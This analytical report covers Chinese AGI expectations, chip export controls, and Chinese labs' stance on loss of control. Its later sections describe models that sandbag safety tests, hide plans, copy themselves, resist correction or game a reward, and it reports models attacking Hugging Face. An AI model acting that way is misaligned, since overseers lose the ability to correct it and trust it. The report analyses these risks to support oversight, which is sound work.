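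The 10 per cent median for researchers who had studied in Asia was double the figure for those from North America and Europe. This is weak evidence of greater alarm, because respondents favour round numbers and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few people change their answers. On a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI, the typical respondent from Asia gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, the same as the typical North American. The Asian group thought extremely good outcomes more likely (15 per cent against 10) and moderately bad ones less likely. On this evidence, researchers educated in Asia are more hopeful about AGI overall but do not dismiss the worst case.

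Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students from 18 to 20 April 2024, about half from each university. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan. Many graduates of these universities will have influential jobs, so the results give some idea of what a future elite thinks. Although both universities have prominent AI programmes, the survey doesn't show what AI researchers think.

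Half the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Tsinghua students were less likely to agree than Peking students. Tsinghua is the more technical university, and more of its students said they were familiar with AI. When the students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Corvino and Li point out that American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking does not suggest that Chinese students are unusually complacent. Among the risks of AI alone, existential risk received the second most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

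The table does not show that Chinese concern fell from 68 to 17 per cent in three years, or that students worry much less than scientists, because the surveys asked different questions and one person could consistently give very different answers to them. Someone who thinks superintelligence, if anyone built it, would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity could tell Zeng and Sun that strong AI poses an existential risk. In the international survey, she would be close to the median. If she also doubted that anyone would ever build superintelligence, she could tell Corvino and Li that she was not worried.

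Chinese respondents seem much more willing to support rules than a halt to AI development, a preference close to the government's own position. About 35 per cent of the students favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed one. Corvino and Li also cite a separate Chinese poll by Zeng's research centre, in which 27 per cent supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 and 6 per cent supported pausing all research on large models. In the same poll, 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models in public-facing services.

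### Which way the answers lean

Calling the technology "strong AI" probably made people more doubtful that it would ever arrive. Some writers use the term for a conscious machine, and several of Zeng and Sun's participants gave consciousness as their reason for thinking it impossible, although the definition did not require it. The label covered superintelligence as well, which probably led participants to give later dates and more of them to see an existential risk. HLMI is also a demanding standard, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. A survey that used 通用人工智能 could have the opposite problem, because people who read the term as "general-purpose AI" might say it already exists.

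Translation may have lowered the students' estimates of danger. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used 前沿人工智能, "frontier AI". A student could take this to mean the best chatbots of April 2024, which were much less frightening than a technology that transforms the world. Corvino and Li tried to word each question to get the same answer in either language, but this is hard to check without giving both versions to bilingual students.

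The way Zeng and Sun recruited participants probably raised both reported belief in strong AI and reported concern about it. Zeng directs a centre for long-term AI and has publicly warned against ignoring existential risk, and his team shared the survey through its own contacts. Those contacts are more likely than the average Chinese engineer to have thought about AGI, and people who dismiss the subject have little reason to answer thirteen questions about it.

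Critics have made a similar complaint about the international surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Both worries have some basis, because respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median chance of extinction of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. But only about a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts and activists did not dominate the sample. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and Sandkühler and colleagues found that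 most groups responded at similar rates.

Political caution is a bigger problem for surveys inside China. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Corvino and Li thought this mattered most for two questions, on which 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI and 61 per cent did not think AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both answers match official policy, though most Americans also favour regulation.

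Caution could also have affected students' answers about danger. In April 2024 the government had just adopted AI+ as a slogan for growth, so the safe answer was that AI would do more good than harm, and 80 per cent of students gave it. The safe answer may be different now that Xi has spoken of loss of control and *Qiushi* has printed a warning about human survival. If a new survey found more worry among Chinese students, part of the increase might come from people who were already worried in 2024 and now feel free to say so. Caution should affect answers about timelines less, because the Party has never announced a date for AGI that respondents could contradict.

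### Newer surveys

Zeng and Sun's fieldwork ended in July 2021, and there doesn't seem to be a newer public survey of AI researchers in China, although a Chinese-language one may have attracted little attention abroad. Their respondents would probably give earlier dates today. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the international estimate for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Progress has been faster than many researchers expected. In 2016, survey respondents thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. Nine years later, models reached gold-medal scores at a different contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad.

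More recent international surveys reveal little about Chinese researchers' views. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of the series that began in 2016. According to its title, researchers expect advanced AI sooner than people had thought, but this describes the whole sample and could be true even if Chinese opinion had not changed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers from around the world in the summer of 2024. That sample is larger, but the poll predates reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more recent, but its ranking of top concerns pools answers from experts in many countries, so it can't show what Chinese experts think.

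In the 2023 survey, the median respondent worldwide thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had roughly even odds of being broadly correct. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers limited interview evidence on Chinese researchers' views. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism about recursive self-improvement. One of them, a professor from China, said that people on the social network Weibo don't believe him when he brings it up, and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented".

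This is second-hand evidence from a handful of people, and the study calls its international comparisons speculative. The professor's description may fit Weibo users and most companies, but it doesn't fit the leaders of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, who by the summer of 2026 were all talking about AI that helps to build AI. None of these surveys covered the three companies' engineers, who may agree with their leaders or with the sceptics on Weibo.

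## How chip controls and scarce compute shape expectations of reaching AGI first

The surveys included few model developers at Chinese companies, but some of these developers have publicly assessed their chances against American rivals. They usually cite a chip shortage as a main reason for the American lead. The shortage may also affect when they expect AGI, but they have said much less about that.

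### How a shortage of chips slows research

A frontier lab trains its main models on tens of thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months. It also needs chips for experiments, which are much smaller, but it has to run many of them because most new ideas fail. Answering customers' requests, known as inference or serving, takes more chips as a product becomes more popular.

Export controls can hurt research even at a successful company. Normally a lab with more customers would spend their money on more chips, but if it can't buy any, each new customer leaves fewer chips for research. To use invented numbers, suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips and uses half for research, while a Chinese lab has 10,000 and needs 80 per cent for its customers. The American lab has ten times as many chips in total but 25 times as many for research, 50,000 against 2,000.

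Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. A hedge fund backed him, but start-ups that depended on outside investors may have been short of both money and chips. Egypt Independent attributes the gap between Chinese and American models to limits on capital as well as computing power.

### The controls in late 2026

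The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began to consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

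The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It is still valuable in China because Chinese chips do not yet match it, particularly for training.

Few H200s arrived, though. Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Beijing was partly responsible for the delay. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was reluctant to rely more on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training,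 probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese chips for running models.

On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused H200s even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

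Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It changed that position in mid-November, and BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries.

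Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). One of the modest data centres that China's industry ministry planned for general AI would have more chips than that.

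The rule counts linked data centres together and also covers outside firms that train models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres. It could use these to answer customers' requests, but a large training run needs chips that can exchange data constantly. The rule is therefore likely to hurt frontier training more than everyday use.

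The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. This suggests that Chinese companies were expected to rent much computing power abroad, although the forecast may also reflect new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Beijing may object to the new rule even though it refuses H200s, because renting abroad gives Chinese companies good chips without taking business from Chinese chipmakers.

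### The AGI-Next summit

Several leaders of Chinese labs discussed the American lead at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on next-generation models. Alibaba used most of its compute to meet existing commitments to customers.

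Lin put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. He called even this figure "highly optimistic", according to a news report quoted by OODA Loop. His estimate was about which company would have the best models, not which would build AGI. But if he also expected AGI within five years, he probably thought an American company would get there first.

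He also saw an advantage in having fewer chips. He said rich labs waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to make their algorithms and hardware work well together. He suggested that Chinese companies might one day design a model and its chip at the same time, though he didn't think this was very likely.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful. He thought Chinese teams could catch up quickly once somebody had shown that a method worked, as they had in electric vehicles, and might do better than the Americans in some areas. China had plenty of electricity and could build infrastructure well, but it lacked good software for its own chips and enough chipmaking capacity, particularly lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. He also said that Chinese businesses were less willing than American ones to pay for AI.

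But Yao thought a more important problem than chips might be that too few people in China were willing to take very risky bets on new methods. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead a new approach to AI by 2027, he named OpenAI, according to Geopolitechs. If he is right about risk-taking, better access to chips would help China catch up but might not be enough for it to lead.

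Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening, even though recent Chinese open-source releases suggested the opposite, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Du (2026) reports in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* that speakers were comparing Chinese models with the best closed American ones.

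Yet Tang did not think China should simply try to match American spending. He asked whether a small improvement was worth another one or two billion dollars, and called brute-force scaling the "dumbest" way to raise the upper limit of intelligence. This view suits a company that can't buy enough chips, but Tang also pointed to the shrinking gap in compute between companies and universities. He said companies had about a thousand times as much as university researchers a few years earlier, and perhaps ten times as much now. Academics could therefore work on continual learning and new model designs, and he expected a major change in methods in 2026.

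All three men had some reason to stress the obstacles, since companies can use a chip shortage to excuse disappointing results and argue for government help. But Lin's account of how Alibaba divided its compute is more useful than a general complaint because it describes exactly how the shortage was holding back research. He also had no obvious commercial reason to rate his own company's chances so low.

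### Reasons for more confidence

Tang sounded much more confident five months later, in June, when he told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model equal to Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of 2026. Mythos's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses had alarmed the White House. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said Moonshot's new Kimi K3 showed China was "certainly getting close".

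Tang's forecast runs until 31 December, and the scores published by September do not show whether it is right. In September, the research company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on an index that combines several tests. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Kimi K3 scored 44, in a comparison that Xiaomi cited when it launched a model that scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE. The Chinese models were clearly behind Claude Opus 5.5, the American leader, but that model had come out months after Mythos. A general index is also a poor test of whether a model can match Mythos at hacking.

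Tang's prediction about Mythos is consistent with his earlier view of the gap. The research group METR evaluated an early version of Mythos in March 2026, so a Chinese equivalent in December would be about nine months behind. American labs have continued to improve their models since then, so a Chinese lab could match Mythos by December and still be as far behind as it was in January, or further.

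Some of the estimates seem to conflict because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 times (Lin, January 2026) | How much more computing power the United States has |
| Less than 20 per cent (Lin, January 2026) | The chance that a Chinese company overtakes the American leaders in three to five years |
| About nine months (from Tang's forecast, June 2026) | The time China needs to match one American model, if he is right |
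| About 12 to 14 points (September 2026) | The difference in general test scores between Opus 5.5 and three leading Chinese models |
| Two generations (November 2026) | How far the H200 is behind Nvidia's best chips |

Chinese labs can be far behind American labs in compute but much closer in test scores, because they can read American research, learn from American products and skip experiments that others have already done. These advantages would help them less if they were in the lead. The nine-month figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly China can follow than of whether it could get ahead.

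Zhipu also reportedly runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. If so, Chinese hardware can support a large AI service, and the company can save its better chips for training. But these chips are not equivalent to an American training cluster of 100,000 GPUs, because Chinese chips are generally less powerful, and chips that answer separate requests do not need to work together as closely as chips that train a single model.

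The Wire China argued that the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 models should correct the impression that Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The releases are good evidence of the labs' abilities and aims, but not of what officials expect.

### Why China had no giant clusters

In an early 2025 ChinaTalk debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, the Believer blamed export controls for China's lack of giant computing clusters and thought China would build them if it had the chips. The Skeptic blamed disbelief in AGI, citing the fact that the million or more chips China added in 2024 had gone to small, scattered centres.

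The number of chips in China is weaker evidence of its ability to build AGI than it seems, because a million chips of different makes, with different software and owners, would be hard to combine into a few large clusters. Many also belonged to local governments and firms that had bought them for other reasons, so the people who wanted to build AGI often did not own the chips. In the United States, several companies that wanted to build AGI were rich enough to build giant clusters on their own.

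Alibaba came closest to having that kind of money. It pledged 380 billion yuan over three years, which ChinaTalk puts at $52.4 billion, more than the company's total capital spending from 2015 to 2024. The Skeptic pointed out that this was only $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon had spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

The difference has since grown. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune, more than twelve times Alibaba's yearly average under the original pledge. Eddie Wu has said Alibaba will spend more than it pledged, so the real ratio may be smaller. Amazon's total also includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

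Alibaba's low spending could mean that it is less convinced than American companies that AGI is near, or that it cannot get enough good chips. In autumn 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the US allows Nvidia to export. The order was worth more than $35 billion at list prices, twice what Alibaba had planned to spend in an average year. Companies willing to pay so much for weaker chips would probably have bought better ones if they could.

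Prices on the unofficial market also suggest a shortage. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow it to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

The Believer was probably right that leading companies wanted many more chips than they could get. This does not prove that they wanted the chips for AGI, because CNA also reports surging demand for ordinary AI services. Lin's remarks suggest that if a company in Alibaba's position got more chips, it would use many of them to serve customers.

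The Believer's argument works less well for the government. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be enough for six clusters of 100,000. By BIS's measure, an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly ten times the computing power that the city of Beijing had at the end of 2025, if the city's figures use the usual format for training. The Chinese government, not American controls, kept these chips out of mainland China, and it could have let them in.

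This decision would badly set back a leadership racing to reach AGI first. It makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and wants a strong chip industry of its own. The Skeptic's conclusion about the leadership therefore looks sound, although the stockpile is better evidence for it than the scattered chips of 2024.

There are other possible explanations. Officials may fear that the United States will cut off supplies or support once Chinese labs depend on them. Washington has changed its policy several times, and Nvidia's sudden halt in November shows that the risk is real. Officials may also have been using the imports as leverage in negotiations. They were apparently willing to let in some H200s for training, so they seem to care about frontier models, but not enough to give up their plans for Chinese chips.

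### Effects on what people expect

A shortage of compute gives Chinese researchers a reason to expect AGI later, but hardly any of them have said publicly that they expect it later for that reason. Lin, Yao and Tang discussed who would lead and which methods would work, but not how many years the controls would delay AGI. Any effect on their timelines therefore has to be inferred.

The delay might not be long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If China matches that rate and has equally good algorithms but a tenth of America's compute, it will reach America's present level in one year. If it has a hundredth of America's compute, it will take two years.

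Slower growth in compute would make more difference. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute that the United States has now. At tenfold growth a year, the United States would get there in four years. If China started with a tenth as much and export controls held its growth to fivefold a year, it would need a little over seven. The threshold and China's growth rate are invented for the example, and nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. In this example, the shortage would delay AGI in China by about three years, which is too little to explain why someone like Huang Tiejun expects AGI around 2045 while others expect it by 2030.

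The evidence that scarcity makes Chinese labs value efficiency is much better. Lin said that a lab with few chips has to optimise its algorithms and infrastructure together, while a very rich lab has little incentive to do so. Zhang Yutong similarly said at Davos that Moonshot had never had the luxury of simply adding compute. Tang's interest in efficiency is harder to attribute to the controls, because he thinks the returns from scaling are falling for everyone.

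The evidence that scarcity makes labs prefer applications is weaker. A company short of chips may choose to sell existing models because it can't train much better ones. But Lin described the reverse, with work for customers taking up compute that his team might have used for research. Chinese policymakers also favoured applications before the chip controls began in 2022, as the State Council's 2017 plan shows.

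Lin's odds are the most direct evidence that scarce compute makes people expect America to stay ahead, because he gave the difference in compute as his reason. Yao's choice of OpenAI also supports this, though he put more weight on willingness to take risks. Neither of them gave a date for AGI or said which country would build it, so we can only infer whether they expect America to reach it first.

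Someone who expects China to come second may also expect it to be close behind. Yao thinks that once a difficult method has been shown to work, Chinese researchers can usually reproduce it within months. If that is also true of AGI, China could have its own version within a year of another country building it first.

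## Do the labs committed to AGI worry about losing control?

A Chinese lab that reached AGI soon after an American one would face the same problem of keeping it under control. Of the five Chinese labs that talk most openly about AGI, Zhipu has said the most in public about that problem. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax seem to have said much less, although some have signed general promises.

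Loss of control is easy to confuse with other safety work. Chinese companies have to keep chatbots from producing banned political content, protect personal data and stop criminals from misusing their models. A lab could do all of this well and still be unable to stop an agent that copies itself to another computer or deceives the people testing it. A test for misuse, such as asking a model for bomb-making instructions, doesn't show whether the model would try to avoid being shut down, which is a question for loss-of-control testing.

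### What the labs have signed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said at the time that AGI brought a crucial responsibility to align AI systems with human values.

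UK officials added more companies to the list in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that several were Chinese, including MiniMax.

Signing the commitments is easier than publishing a framework or putting it into practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, treats these as three separate steps. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy in other countries too. By then the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published both a strategy for reducing risks and the results of its own tests for frontier risks.

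Seventeen Chinese companies have also endorsed a domestic set of safety commitments, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were among the first to sign. The sixth commitment is to assess new applications such as agents and robots for bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements". That phrase could cover an agent that escapes human control or a robot that sometimes fails to stop. The commitment sets no threshold at which a company must halt its work.

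AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of these commitments in 2025. Its absence may mean little, because the second document may have been only a plan for future work that no company had signed yet. DeepSeek was also reportedly among the companies that explained in July 2025 how they had carried out their first-round commitments.

### The safety part of Tang Jie's letter

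Tang gave safety much more prominence in July 2026 than he had in January. In his January letter to staff, on the day Zhipu listed, he named four priorities for the year, none of them safety: the GLM-5 model, new architectures, reinforcement learning that generalises better, and continual learning. In his letter of 11 July announcing Zhipu's two-year plan, he included "extreme safety governance" as one of four "engines", alongside long tasks, autonomous agents and self-training. He wrote that it was the one he most wanted to stress.

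Tang rejected the approach of adding safety measures to a finished model. He wrote that Zhipu would build human ethics, social norms and national laws into the model's value function as basic axioms. Zhipu also planned to put resources on the order of 10 billion into mechanistic interpretability, research that traces a model's decisions to the activity inside its neural network. Tang added that research on superintelligence had to advance together with "superalignment", research on keeping such a system to human goals.

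He gave events abroad as a reason for urgency. He wrote that foreign companies had held back their best models because of the risks, and that their leaders were warning that AI would change the global balance of power.

The interpretability pledge is very large for a company of Zhipu's size. Tang did not name a currency, but if he meant yuan, 10 billion is about $1.5 billion, and almost six times the 1.7 billion yuan a year that Zhipu's model platform was earning in March 2026. He also gave no yearly breakdown, and "resources" could include computing time and staff as well as cash.

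Zhipu's later financial plans give more detail on self-improvement than on safety. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that Zhipu raised about $5 billion in September and allocated about 60 per cent of the net proceeds to its next models and its "fully self-training system". 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) gives the total as 33.5 billion yuan and describes the whole 60 per cent as funding for recursive self-improvement. Neither outlet reports an amount for interpretability. Zhipu may still keep its pledge, since the remaining 13 billion yuan or so would cover it.

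Tang's safety plans also conflict with some of his other plans. He wants to let the system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers no longer limit how fast it improves. But those engineers are the people most likely to notice if something goes wrong. He expects AI to later learn what "I" means, then to touch on human emotions and eventually consciousness. He presented this as progress and did not ask whether a system with a sense of self might resist correction.

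Near the end, Tang wrote that anything short of the summit would be failure. But under the Seoul commitments, Zhipu has promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds.

### What obeying national law would achieve

Tang wrote that AI must serve human welfare and national strategy, and he listed law as one of the model's axioms, along with ethics and social norms. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, quoted him as writing that AI should be loyal to national law, but that phrase is not in the Chinese text.

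A model that obeyed the law would avoid much of what people fear from out-of-control AI. Breaking into servers, stealing money to pay for computing power and injuring people are all crimes. OpenAI's models would not have attacked Hugging Face in July if they had followed laws against hacking. Law is also more precise than "human values", and engineers can turn many legal rules into test cases.

However, legislators wrote the law for people and companies. It isn't obviously a crime for a program to do badly on purpose in a safety test, hide a plan from its developers, or copy itself to another of the same company's machines. These are some of the behaviours that would make a system hardest to correct. A rule that the model must accept correction and shutdown would address this more directly, but Tang did not mention one.

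It is also unclear how Zhipu would turn laws into axioms. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from a given situation. These estimates are learned numbers that the system weighs against each other, whereas an axiom allows no exceptions.

In an invented example, a lawful way of finishing a task earns 6 points and an illegal way earns 10. The trainers catch the illegal way one time in five and deduct 15 points when they do. The illegal way still earns 7 points on average, so the model learns to prefer it. To prevent this, Zhipu would need either to block illegal actions altogether, which requires a way to recognise them, or to punish them so reliably that they earn less on average than lawful ones. Tang did not say which he meant, and he may have used "axioms" only as a metaphor for teaching values early in training.

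Even with a perfect set of laws, developers would not be sure whether a model had adopted them or only behaved well while people were watching, so the interpretability research is the part of Tang's plan that bears most directly on loss of control. OhmyNews similarly says that engineers need to see inside the model to check whether the axioms work.

OhmyNews also argues that users can remove a filter but not values this deep. Tang hopes to give a model values that users can't remove, but nobody has shown that this can be done. Developers give today's models their values through training, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows this.

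Tang regards openness as a form of safety. He wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Outside researchers can find faults in an open model that its developers missed, but Zhipu can't recall copies people have already made, even if a fault turns out to be dangerous.

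### Who checks a model that improves itself

In September Tang described a case of AI improving the system that runs it. Zhipu had moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely onto Chinese chips in two weeks and made it handle 3.2 times as much work. An agent powered by GLM-5.3 did most of this, according to Yicai. Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that its smallest loop already existed. People still set the goals, designed the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change.

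Most of the agent's feedback came from automatic checks of whether a calculation was right, where the time was going and which option ran faster. In one case the agent found why data transfers were delaying other work, and the fix cut the time lost to them from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Engineers can confirm a result like this by running the software. The checks would not show whether a change had made the model harder to supervise, but that is hardly a concern when the agent is only speeding up serving software.

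Losing control is a bigger concern for what Zhipu plans next. The company wants agents to attempt tasks, write the programs that check the answers, and judge whether the tasks can be solved. Models would also produce training data for their successors. Zhipu would check this data using rules, test runs and other models, and people would review a sample. If the model that writes the tests has a blind spot, the next model could inherit it and still pass the tests.

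A commentary from the *Economic Observer*, republished as 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), proposes separating these jobs so that no single system controls the whole loop. People would have to approve every major change. The commentary's rules become stricter as the AI does more:

| What the AI does | What the commentary would require |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
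| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation from other systems, and saved logs |
| Proposes its own ideas and changes its own structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
| Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development, and joint international evaluation of every experiment |

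Zhipu's September work mostly fits the description of optimising towards a fixed goal. Letting a model rewrite its own code would probably require outside tests, and perhaps a licence. The human review Tang described takes place inside the company.

That month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory set out their own stages of AI self-improvement in a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". They wanted each update to be shown safe in verified testing environments before anyone deployed it, according to CNA. Tang's warning about human oversight, which Li reported, followed in November.

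### The other four labs

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek does not seem to have warned publicly about losing control of AI. In the unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors, which 格隆汇 also published, he said that DeepSeek began with great goodwill towards the world and a belief that its work was useful to humanity, but those intentions would not protect against a system that didn't share them. His silence is striking because he told the same investors that AGI should build its own successors. But he rarely speaks in public about anything, so his silence is weaker evidence of his views than it would be if he spoke often.

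Chen Deli, a senior researcher on his staff, has been more pessimistic. He told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten many jobs within five to ten years, and said technology companies should act as society's defenders. His worry was about job losses from AI that works as intended, rather than about losing control of it.

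In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek reported how well the model refused harmful requests and resisted "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Those tests cover misuse and harmful content. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had also tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks. Self-replication is directly relevant to loss of control, but DeepSeek did not publish the results. Such tests have become more important since August 2026, when DeepSeek developed software that gives its models more freedom to run code and use other programs.

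In his September 2025 speech on superintelligence, Eddie Wu of Alibaba asked how people would live with AI more intelligent than themselves. He said he was optimistic and described how people and AI would work together, but he did not discuss what people should do if such a system stopped following instructions. Yet he expects future models to keep changing themselves as people use them, so testing a model's safety before release would give people little information about the version they were using a month later.

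MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments. Its researchers' article "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution" describes how the company's 2.7 model updated its memory and built up skills while running experiments. Moonshot was not an original signatory, and Yang Zhilin's best-known remark about AGI is about how much it matters, not how to control it.

The table compares what the five labs have said and done. "Not established" means a company may have done something without attracting much attention.

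| Lab | Public statement on loss of control | Signed commitment | Published risk evaluation | Dedicated spending or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang's letter and later remarks | Seoul, 2024; Chinese industry alliance | Hacking ability, in GLM-5.3's model card; had not fulfilled the Seoul commitments in 2025 | About 10 billion promised for interpretability; actual spending not established |
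| DeepSeek | None found from Liang; Chen spoke about jobs | Chinese industry alliance | Harmful content and jailbreaks; reported self-replication tests unpublished | Not established |
| Alibaba | Brief optimism in Wu's speech | Chinese industry alliance | Not established | Not established |
| MiniMax | Not established | Seoul, by February 2025 | Had not fulfilled the Seoul commitments in 2025 | Not established |
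| Moonshot | Not established | Not an original Seoul signatory | Not established | Not established |

### Do weaker models explain the quiet?

Some engineers say that catastrophe seems distant because they are behind. Researchers at leading Chinese labs told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Mint (2026) carried in September, that they still trailed American labs by months or more. Some thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity's existence.

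Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gave the newspaper a similar explanation. She said people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because their models are closer to the frontier, and that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

Tang's letter supports this explanation, since the warnings he cited came from foreign companies. The explanation also fits Zhipu, which has spoken most about control and has made some of the boldest claims about its models' abilities. In August it said it had matched Anthropic's Mythos, according to the *Journal*.

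But a lag of a few months is a poor reason not to worry. If American labs are already seeing dangerous behaviour, Chinese labs should expect to see it within a year or so. American labs also began to warn the public when their models were much weaker than China's are now. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and Moonshot had models that competed with OpenAI's o1, which was far more capable than anything those three companies had in 2023.

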